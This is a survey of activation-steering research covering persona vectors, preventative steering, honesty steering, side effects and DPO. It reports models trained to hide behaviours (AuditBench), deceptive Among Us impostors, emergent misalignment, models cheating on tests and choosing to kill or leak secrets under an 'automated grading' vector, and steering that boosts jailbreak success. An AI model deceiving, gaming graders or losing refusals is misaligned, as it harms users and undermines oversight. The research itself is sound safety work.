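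Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built their vectors from prompts that asked the model to show a trait. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found no relationship between separation and the average trait score of free-form answers (correlation −0.045). This doesn't directly contradict the other results, because Bas and Novak measured separation as the gap between positive and negative examples without dividing by the spread. They also scored how much of the trait appeared in the answers, not how much steering had added, so a useless vector could score well if the model already showed the trait.

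### The concept or the answer letter

None of the multiple-choice results show whether the vector affects the model's idea of expected behaviour or just its preference for a letter. If "C" meant "expected" when researchers built the vector, a higher score for "C" could reflect either one. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the two by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters.

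They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. They built vectors for moving between each pair of labels in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. If the letters are later reassigned so that A means expected, a vector that moves the model toward the concept "expected" should favour A, while one that moves it toward the letter C should still favour C.

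The table shows how much steering raised the log-probability of the target relative to the starting label, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Gain for the original letter | Gain for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
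| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The original letter gained more than the concept under every reassignment. The second and third rows, where every label has a new letter, allow a rough estimate of each part. Suppose the vector gives the target letter a lead of $s$ and the target concept a lead of $c$, with the third option midway on average. In these rows, either the target concept now has the letter that the vector pushes down, or the starting concept has the letter that it pushes up. The letter effect therefore takes $s/2$ away from the concept's gain, and the concept effect likewise takes $c/2$ away from the letter's. Averaging the two rows gives

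$$s - \tfrac{c}{2} = 3.04, \qquad c - \tfrac{s}{2} = -0.65$$

so $s$ is about 3.6 and $c$ about 1.2. Together they come to 4.8, close to the 4.63 measured with the letters unchanged. On this estimate, about three quarters of the apparent success came from the letters and a quarter from the concepts.

The letter effect also came mostly from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues identified the directions that most affect the model's choice between letters. These made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing them did not make the rest of the vector follow the concept better.

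The finding depends on where in the network researchers steer. Gao and colleagues ran this test about three quarters of the way through each network, when the model is close to choosing its output, and recorded the activations just before the answer. Halfway through, the concept gained more than the letter (0.126 against 0.065 on a probability scale). Panickssery and colleagues steer earlier still, at layer 13 of 32, so the audit probably overstates the problem for their vectors.

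Results varied on other tasks. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, steering followed the letter overall, although with Qwen it tended to follow the concept. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements, steering followed the concept under all five reassignments. But Gao and colleagues used middle layers for that dataset, so the choice of layer, rather than the task, may explain the difference. An intervention on attention heads, modelled on Inference-Time Intervention, also followed the letters on NormBank.

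One remedy is to reorder the options so that both prompts in a pair end with the same letter, as *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does. The vector then can't contain a simple difference between "A" and "B".

Free-form answers don't involve choosing a letter. Gao and colleagues applied Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors to two Llama 2 models and had language models rate 918 responses, checking a sample against human ratings. Adding the hallucination vector raised the rating for that behaviour by 1.60 points, and adding the sycophancy vector raised its rating by 1.11, although it had not helped on the multiple-choice version. The refusal vector had produced a large multiple-choice gain, but its effect on free-form answers was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. In Panickssery and colleagues' own ratings of free-form answers,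 refusal in the smaller model also barely changed, from 4.60 when they subtracted the vector to 4.62 when they added it.

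## From a written description to a trait vector

The steering vectors in the last section depend on paired examples, and somebody has to write a new set for every behaviour. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates this work by having a language model write the examples from a trait's name and a short description of it.

### How the pipeline works

The language model uses the description to write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair for the trait and the other for its opposite. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, half for building the vector and half for testing it. In examples from *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), the prompt for evil calls for answers that aim to harm people, and the prompt for sycophancy instructs the model to agree with users even if this makes its answers less accurate. A typical question,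 from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

The model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge, usually GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it shows the intended character and one for coherence. The program keeps only answers that reach 50 on both scores. For each kind of prompt, it averages the model's activations over the words of these answers. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector.

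Because the answers are free-form, the vector avoids the option-letter problem that Gao and colleagues found. The written prompts also determine what counts as the opposite of a trait; for sycophancy, Wu and Henriksson chose candour.

The pipeline only works if the model will act out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two open models. On Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were weak at first and grew clearly stronger under steering, 24 were already strong without it, and one did not respond. On gpt-oss-20b, the numbers were 18, 29 and 5. gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples of the remaining trait, evil, so there was nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model (one with further training on a smaller dataset) did bring the trait out. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge in these tests, although its scores followed a similar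 pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's in a check on three traits.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the method on OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. They could extract working vectors after just 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from general text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model. The evil trait developed quickly, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

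### Reading a trait from the activations

A persona vector can also be used to predict how strongly a trait will show in a model's response. The system prompt affects the model's activations before the model generates any text, so a program can make the prediction by measuring how far those activations lie along the vector.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested such scores on system prompts that called for a trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, but less for sycophancy (about 56%) and hallucination (34%). These figures show how well the scores track the wording of the prompt, which is easier than tracking the model's later behavior.

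The same measurement can be used to screen training data. For each question, a program can measure how much further along the vector the training answer lies than the model's own answer, then remove the examples with the largest gaps. *Concept Influence* (2026) compared vector-based filters with influence functions, an older technique that estimates each example's effect on the trained model. The vector-based filters reduced sycophancy more in Qwen2.5-7B, and reduced both evil and sycophancy more in Llama 3.1 8B.

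### Subtracting the vector while the model runs

The simplest way to reduce a trait is to subtract its vector while the model generates text. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did this for sycophancy and hallucination in three chat models. Trait scores began between 4% and 34% and fell below 6% in every case. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced it to 40%.

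Subtracting a trait vector does more harm when the model needs something that lies along the same direction. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Chen and Arditi suggest that the model represents new facts and invented ones similarly, since its earlier training supported neither. Subtracting enough of the hallucination vector to return hallucination to its original level cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

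Steering may be especially likely to harm small models' answers. When Wu and Henriksson tested Qwen3-4B on school exam questions, steering it toward the opposite of any of their seven traits lowered the quality of its answers. The opposites "factual" and "serious" were among the most harmful. The 32-billion-parameter version showed no significant change.

### Adding the vector during training

Preventative steering instead adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations throughout fine-tuning, then removes it when training ends. In Chen and Arditi's experiment, this also returned hallucination to its original level, but the model kept 79% accuracy on the new facts and nearly all of its MMLU score.

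A simple model with one number shows why pushing toward a trait can reduce it later. Let $a$ be the model's starting position along the vector, $d$ the position that best fits the training data, and $s$ the strength of the added vector. Ordinary training moves the model from $a$ to $d$. With the vector switched on, the activations already sit at $a+s$, so training only has to supply the remaining $d-a-s$. Once the vector is gone, the model is at

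$$a + (d - a - s) = d - s$$

Suppose the model starts at 0 and the data fit best at 3. Without steering, training moves the model to 3. With a vector of strength 2, training moves it only to 1. With strength 4, the vector overshoots the best fit, so training moves the model in the opposite direction, to −1.

The final position doesn't depend on $a$, so the method should also weaken a trait that the model already has. If the training data don't contain the trait, the method should reduce it below its starting level. When Chen and Arditi trained on ordinary medical answers, adding the sycophancy or hallucination vector reduced these traits from their normal levels to about zero, with almost no change in MMLU scores.

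### Testing the explanation

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of manipulation and cruelty. The model's evil score reached 91.7 out of 100 without protection and 33.3 with the evil vector added at strength 2.

Grant and colleagues found that protection kept improving as the vector's strength increased, even though the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) did not keep falling. The loss fell at low strengths and was lowest at 0.75, but at strength 2 it was higher than with no vector. The evil score was 63.3 at strength 1 and 2.8 at strength 9. A common account is that the vector "explains away" the evil in the data, because a model that already predicts evil answers well leaves little error for training to correct. That account predicts a lower loss whenever the vector is present, which doesn't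 fit the result at strength 2.

This result is consistent with the one-number model. Above the best-fitting strength, the vector adds more of the trait than the data contain, so the loss rises and training pushes the activations away from the trait. Grant and colleagues measured this reversal directly, finding that training pushed the activations toward evil along the vector when the vector was absent and away from evil when it was applied at strength 2. The method also reduced evil in a model that already had the trait, by roughly as much as it prevented in a fresh model at the same strength.

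They then controlled the direction of the push without adding any vector. When they forced training always to push away from evil along the vector, the score after one pass through the evil data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it toward evil, the score reached 97.7 even on harmless data, although the model's answers became much less coherent. The direction of the push therefore has a causal effect.

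But the model can also learn evil in other ways. When Grant and colleagues removed the push along the vector and left the rest of training alone, the evil score barely changed, from 90.0 to 89.6. The original model shows almost no evil. After preventative steering at strength 2, the model's activations lay further from evil along the vector than the original model's did, yet its evil score was 33.3, so position along the vector alone can't explain the score.

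Another possibility is that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present, as a cue. If so, any vector should remove the trait. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. However, most of the remaining evil disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training, so the behaviour was partly tied to its context.

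A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are evil" during training instead of a vector. The explaining-away account fits better here, because Grant and colleagues found that such prompts lowered the loss. But a prompt can often still bring out the trait after training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained this way on insecure code behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back.

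### Where preventative steering falls short

Strong protection can also stop the model from learning things it should learn. Grant and colleagues wrote a version of the evil answers entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model could learn along with the evil. Without protection, 99.4% of the trained model's output was in capitals. That fell to 50.8% with the evil vector at strength 2, and at strength 3 or above the vector largely blocked the habit.

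Hallucination is the hardest of the three main traits to prevent. In Grant and colleagues' tests, the vector reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, training moved the model slightly away from the hallucination vector even without protection, so there was no movement toward it to counteract.

Tang and colleagues got similarly modest results when they fine-tuned three models on data full of each trait. Without steering, this training raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores after training with the vector at strength 3, the highest they tried.

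| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

MMLU and coherence scores did not drop much, as in the original work, but much of the trait remained. The trait scores can't be compared fairly with the figures below 6% for subtraction, because Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original models, which showed far less of each trait to begin with.

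Chen and Arditi succeeded with hallucination under easier conditions. They trained on true facts, which encourage hallucination only indirectly, and added the vector at every layer. Tang et al. and Grant et al. used answers that displayed the trait and steered a single layer. Either difference could explain their weaker results.

The evil vector has worked better against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad answers in four fields to test whether it could learn them without becoming worse elsewhere. Adding the evil vector during training reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 96.6% on average, but sometimes also kept the model from learning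 the narrow task. On medical questions, for example, the share of bad answers fell from 52% to 30%. Mixing in 5% of carefully chosen harmless examples reduced general misalignment almost as much, by 94.3%, without impairing the narrow learning.

Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from supplied answers. In Kaczér and colleagues' test on school maths, ordinary training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. The steered model writes the attempts it learns from, so the vector may have made those attempts worse. With an evil system prompt instead of the vector, accuracy still reached 91%.

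*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared four existing defences and a new one in nine setups, each with one trait the model should learn and one it should not. Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs. The new method attaches a small add-on network, already trained to show the unwanted trait, while the model trains, then discards it. This did better on average, but the confidence intervals were too wide to say by how much.

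### Steering toward honesty

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related method to honesty. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts that are identical except for a closing instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. The model writes an answer under each prompt, and a simple classifier learns to separate the activations of the two kinds of answer. The classifier supplies both the honesty direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

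A program can use the boundary to change only the tokens on the dishonest side. One of the study's two new methods moves each of these tokens to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects them across the boundary, so tokens close to it move very little. The table compares both methods with adding a fixed vector. On its scale, the boundary is at 0, the average for dishonest answers is at −1, and the average for honest answers is at 1. The strength of each method is set to move a typical dishonest token to the honest average.

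| Token's position | After fixed vector | After target method | After mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Herbster and colleagues built the direction once, from the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and tried it in four new settings. MASK tests whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. Among Us is a social deduction game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, called crewmates, and the researchers steered only the impostors. AuditBench consists of models trained to hide a particular behaviour, which an investigating AI agent tries to uncover. The last setting was a copy of Llama with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice.

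| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | Crewmates' wins | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench | Hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| Emergent misalignment | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The MASK and Among Us gains also appeared on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. The last two rows matter most for oversight because the direction came from the original model and still worked on copies changed by further training. A developer could therefore extract an honesty vector from a trusted model and use it when questioning later versions.

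The target method scored highest but made Llama's everyday answers worse. Llama's activations for ordinary, harmless requests lie close to the honesty boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method moves many tokens that have nothing to do with lying. A judge comparing answers to everyday requests preferred the target method's answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, and the mirror method's about 42% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. An impostor can also lose at Among Us by playing badly, so the mirror method's 80% is better evidence of honesty than the target method's 95%.

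In the model with emergent misalignment, honesty steering raised the MASK score above the original model's, but it reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions only from about 41% to between 21% and 24%.

Earlier work had found that steering for honesty had a weak effect. One study reduced lies on MASK by about 15%, compared with 60% for Herbster and colleagues. They attribute much of the difference to the quality and specificity of their contrast data, and to searching every layer for the best place to steer. Their new steering rules can't be the main reason, because a fixed vector built from the same scenarios reached 77.1% on MASK. The difference could still come from the data, the choice of layer or other differences between the studies, and we can't separate these effects from this comparison.

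If they are right about the data, a short description may not be enough for a trait like honesty. Their scenarios specify what the model did, what it must disclose, and that leaving something out counts as a lie. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tries to learn honesty steering from less. It uses gradient-based training and needs no preference labels beyond a name for the axis, but it is not yet stable on larger models.

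Herbster and colleagues' method requires access to the model's activations, so it cannot be used on models available only through a company's interface. The best layer was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so each new model needs its own search. The researchers caution that a single direction may not cover every form of misbehaviour.

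## Side effects of steering vectors on other behaviours

Subtracting a hallucination vector made one model lose much of its new knowledge, and one way of steering toward honesty made everyday answers worse. Researchers found these side effects because they tested for them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered one behaviour at a time in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) and scored every answer on 67 behaviours, from empathy and humour to secure coding and refusal.

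### The cross-effect matrix

The results form a table, called a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. One cell, for instance, shows how steering initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) affects the use of examples.

To fill in that cell, the researchers build an initiative vector from about 50 prompt pairs. They find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays coherent. The model then answers 96 prompts at five evenly spaced strengths, running from full subtraction to full addition, with four answers per strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rates each answer's use of examples from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, a straight line fitted to the 20 ratings has a slope $\beta_p$, and the cell is

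$$\Delta = w \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\beta_p$$

where $w$ is the width of the range of strengths. If a prompt's ratings rise steadily from 2.0 at full subtraction to 2.8 at full addition, that prompt contributes 0.8. For initiative and examples on Gemma-3-4B, the average was 0.91. The whole matrix takes about 128,000 answers per model, each rated on all 67 behaviours.

In each model, 47 to 52 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and only these count as steered. Of the tested pairs of a vector and another behaviour, 33% showed a statistically significant side effect on Gemma-3-4B and about 50% did on the other two models, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small check, random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007.

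All of these figures depend on a language model's ratings. A second model from another family agreed closely with the first (correlation 0.93), but people may not see the same changes. One researcher rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the two sets of ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four behaviours.

### Elaborate and terse answers

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It runs from punchy, minimal answers to answers with more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step teaching. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly when it declines a request raised initiative by 1.09 points, one of the largest side effects in the study.

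Overlapping definitions alone don't explain the pattern, because the strongest pattern in unsteered answers explained only about 9% to 10% of the variation. Length doesn't fully explain it either, since it accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

About half of the individual side effects stay largely the same when this pattern is removed. On the two Gemma models, these include most of the effect on core safety behaviours, so a developer who corrected for wordiness would still have to check safety separately.

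### Two kinds of symmetry

Two questions about side effects are easy to confuse: whether subtracting a vector reverses the side effects of adding it, and whether steering behaviour A affects B in the same way that steering B affects A.

A small linear model shows that the answers can differ. Let $v_A$ be the vector that steers A, and let $r_B$ be the direction in which the rating for B rises. At a small strength α, steering A changes B by

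$$\alpha\,(v_A\cdot r_B)$$

Steering B changes A by $\alpha\,(v_B\cdot r_A)$. This change depends on two different directions and can be positive or negative and of any size. Changing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses it exactly.

Suppose A is thoroughness, with $v_A=(1,0)$ and $r_A=(1,-0.5)$, and B is openness about uncertainty, with $v_B=(0,1)$ and $r_B=(0.5,1)$. At strength 1, each vector raises its target behaviour by 1. Steering toward thoroughness also raises openness by 0.5, but steering toward openness lowers thoroughness by 0.5.

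Ong and colleagues found the same opposition between the two behaviours on Gemma-3-4B. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, depending on the model. When they split the prompts into random halves, at least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

Developers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity of two steering vectors. This measure is the same in both directions, so it must predict the wrong sign for one effect in every opposed pair. In the tests, it explained 6% of the variation in side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best adjusted version reached 23%. Opposed pairs are a minority, so they can't fully explain the poor fit. The two vectors in the example have a similarity of 0, yet each changes the other's behaviour. A vector's side effect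 depends on how it lines up with the direction that raises the other behaviour's rating, which can differ from that behaviour's steering vector.

There is better evidence that reversing a vector's sign reverses its side effects. Each line in the matrix covers both subtraction and addition, and straight lines fitted well. Ong and colleagues detected some curvature, but allowing for it typically explained only another 6% to 8% of the variation in ratings. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) likewise summarises each vector's effect on safety as a slope from subtraction to addition. Its results suggest that adding and subtracting a vector have roughly equal and opposite effects on refusal, although a slope between two endpoints can hide a difference in the size of the two effects.

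Reversing a steering vector doesn't always reverse its side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), weak steering toward some concepts slightly raised a small model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Reversing the sign turned some of these gains into losses and eliminated others.

Even when subtraction reduces the intended behaviour, it may lower accuracy because the model needed that behaviour. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, studied a reasoning model's habit of checking its conclusions by a different method. They took the direction for this habit from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, instead of from paired prompts. Subtracting it cut the habit from 13 uses per answer to 9 and shortened the reasoning by 14%, but accuracy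 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so the drop is one problem and could be chance.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. Their method resembles the linear example, with one extra step. From about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers, they learn a direction $r_B$ for each behaviour's rating and a matrix $W$ that predicts how activations change over the next four or five layers. The forecast for steering A is

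$$(W v_A)\cdot r_B$$

This method can cover behaviours that have no working steering vector of their own, since it needs only a way to recognise them.

For the 10% of side effects it ranked largest, the forecast predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity did almost as well on the 10% it ranked largest, at 66% to 75%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The forecast was better at ranking all of a vector's side effects. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

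The tenth of side effects predicted to be largest included only 18% to 23% of those that were actually in the largest tenth, so a developer who tested only the predicted ones would miss about four in five of the largest effects. The size of a side effect depends mostly on the behaviour being measured, because some behaviours change under almost any steering. Testing these sensitive behaviours first would find more of the large changes, but identifying them requires steering a model many times.

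### Refusal and jailbreaks

Steering toward traits unrelated to safety can still weaken a model's safety training. Li and colleagues steered six models toward traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them harmful requests. Without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, steering raised the share by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait and model.

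They attribute this to overlap with a refusal direction, built by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Under one type of jailbreak, the closer a vector was to that direction, the less successful attacks were in five of the six models, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. But Ong and colleagues found that similarity to their refusal vector did not predict the effect on refusal in any of their three models.

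The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues chose a refusal direction that had already proved effective at controlling refusal and tested it against attacks. Ong and colleagues rated how strictly models refused ordinary and borderline requests. Overlap also explains only part of the effect Li and colleagues found. When they removed the refusal component from their steering vectors, the average effect on harmful answers shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. A vector with little overlap could therefore still make a model less safe.

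### Steering toward automated grading

A contrast can also affect safety when neither side describes good or bad behaviour. The LessWrong post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* builds a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. In the post's example, one prompt says that a script will check the answer against the correct one, and the other says that a person will read and rate it.

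Steering toward the script made the model more likely to kill or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. It also gave more answers on TruthfulQA that contradicted its own knowledge, and seemed less agreeable and more Machiavellian in conversation. Steering toward the human grader mostly had the opposite effects, but it made the model more sycophantic and made it cheat more on one coding test.

The prompts differ both in who grades the answer and in whether the grade depends on correctness or general quality. A commenter rebuilt the vector, separated these two differences and included a random vector for comparison. In each table cell, the first number comes from subtracting the vector at strength 0.1 and the second from adding it. The grading gap measures how far the model pursues a flawed grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

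| Vector | Killing | Leaking | Grading gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated versus human grading | 54% / 88% | 72% / 88% | 13 / 23 | 87.0% / 82.3% |
| Machine versus human only | 72% / 72% | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 | 87.0% / 83.8% |
| Correctness versus quality only | 56% / 78% | 50% / 92% | 18 / 15 | 84.8% / 84.2% |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 78% / 62% | 18 / 17 | 84.1% / 85.1% |

The idea of a machine grader seems to cause the grading gap and the false answers, while grading for correctness seems to cause the violence and leaks. The evidence on leaks is weak, however, because the random vector changed leaking by 16 points, as much as the original vector did, and by 46 points at strength 0.3. The random vector barely affected the grading gap or TruthfulQA at either strength, so those results are more convincing.

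A developer could not have foreseen any of these side effects from cosine similarity. The commenter found a similarity of only 0.02 between the automated-grading vector and one that contrasted ruthless with ethical behaviour.

The post also describes a vector that contrasts human grading with no mention of grading. Steering toward human grading reduced harmful actions in the fictional scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase them. The post therefore attributes the harm mainly to steering toward automated grading rather than away from human grading. The method was tested on only one model, and the post expresses uncertainty about how to interpret the results.

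### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can also change behaviour by simply asking the model, so the side effects of steering matter most in comparison with those of a prompt. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, whether it addresses the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

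$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

On AxBench, an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets a total of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. Even simple baselines outperformed steering with sparse autoencoders on this benchmark. Some steering methods have since beaten prompting on it, but the only side effects it measures are changes in relevance and fluency.

Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven side effects. The additions included effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Any activation-steering method that made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did also caused more side effects on average. This held in over 99% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, and in about 90% when most of the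 weight fell on a few of them.

The table gives results for English prompts on the smaller model, as changes in score on the 0-to-2 scales. A-PSR is a trained method that steers every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

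A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt can, but with more severe side effects. The average difference, which most studies of paired prompts use, does worse than prompting on all three measures. The setup may disadvantage it, because Yang and colleagues steered this model at layer 20 of 26, later than the middle layers where such vectors tend to work best.

The task also suits prompting because most of the concepts are topics that are easy to request in an answer, and the main comparison tests only adding a concept, not suppressing one. Prompts did less well in Fang and colleagues' tests, which tried to change how a model reasons partway through a problem. On competition mathematics, inserted instructions produced the intended reasoning strategy in 43% of cases, compared with 62% for vectors built from contrasting examples and 76% for sparse-autoencoder features. Those tests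 did not measure side effects.

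## Chosen and rejected answers in preference training

Preference training changes the model once, whereas a developer who steers with a vector has to add it every time the model runs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the most familiar version of preference training.

### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from a model of how people choose between two answers. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a hidden number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives the chance that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as

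$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The derivation also needs a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is normally a copy of the model from before preference training. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

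$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving for the reward:

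$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is β times the answer's change in log-probability from the reference model. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, write this change as

$$\Delta(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

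Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\bigl[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The input to $\sigma$, β times the difference between the two changes, is called the margin. Each training step moves the weights in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The step is scaled by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.12 at a margin of 2. This factor never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss.

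DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to RLHF's in 58% of comparisons. The trained models had at most 6 billion parameters.

### Turning a description into pairs

The usual way to build a preference pair is to sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person or a model which is better, but the two answers are often about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) instead creates each pair from a description of the wanted trait. The model answers once under a prompt that asks for the trait and once under a prompt that asks for its opposite. The method labels the first answer as chosen without evaluating either one.

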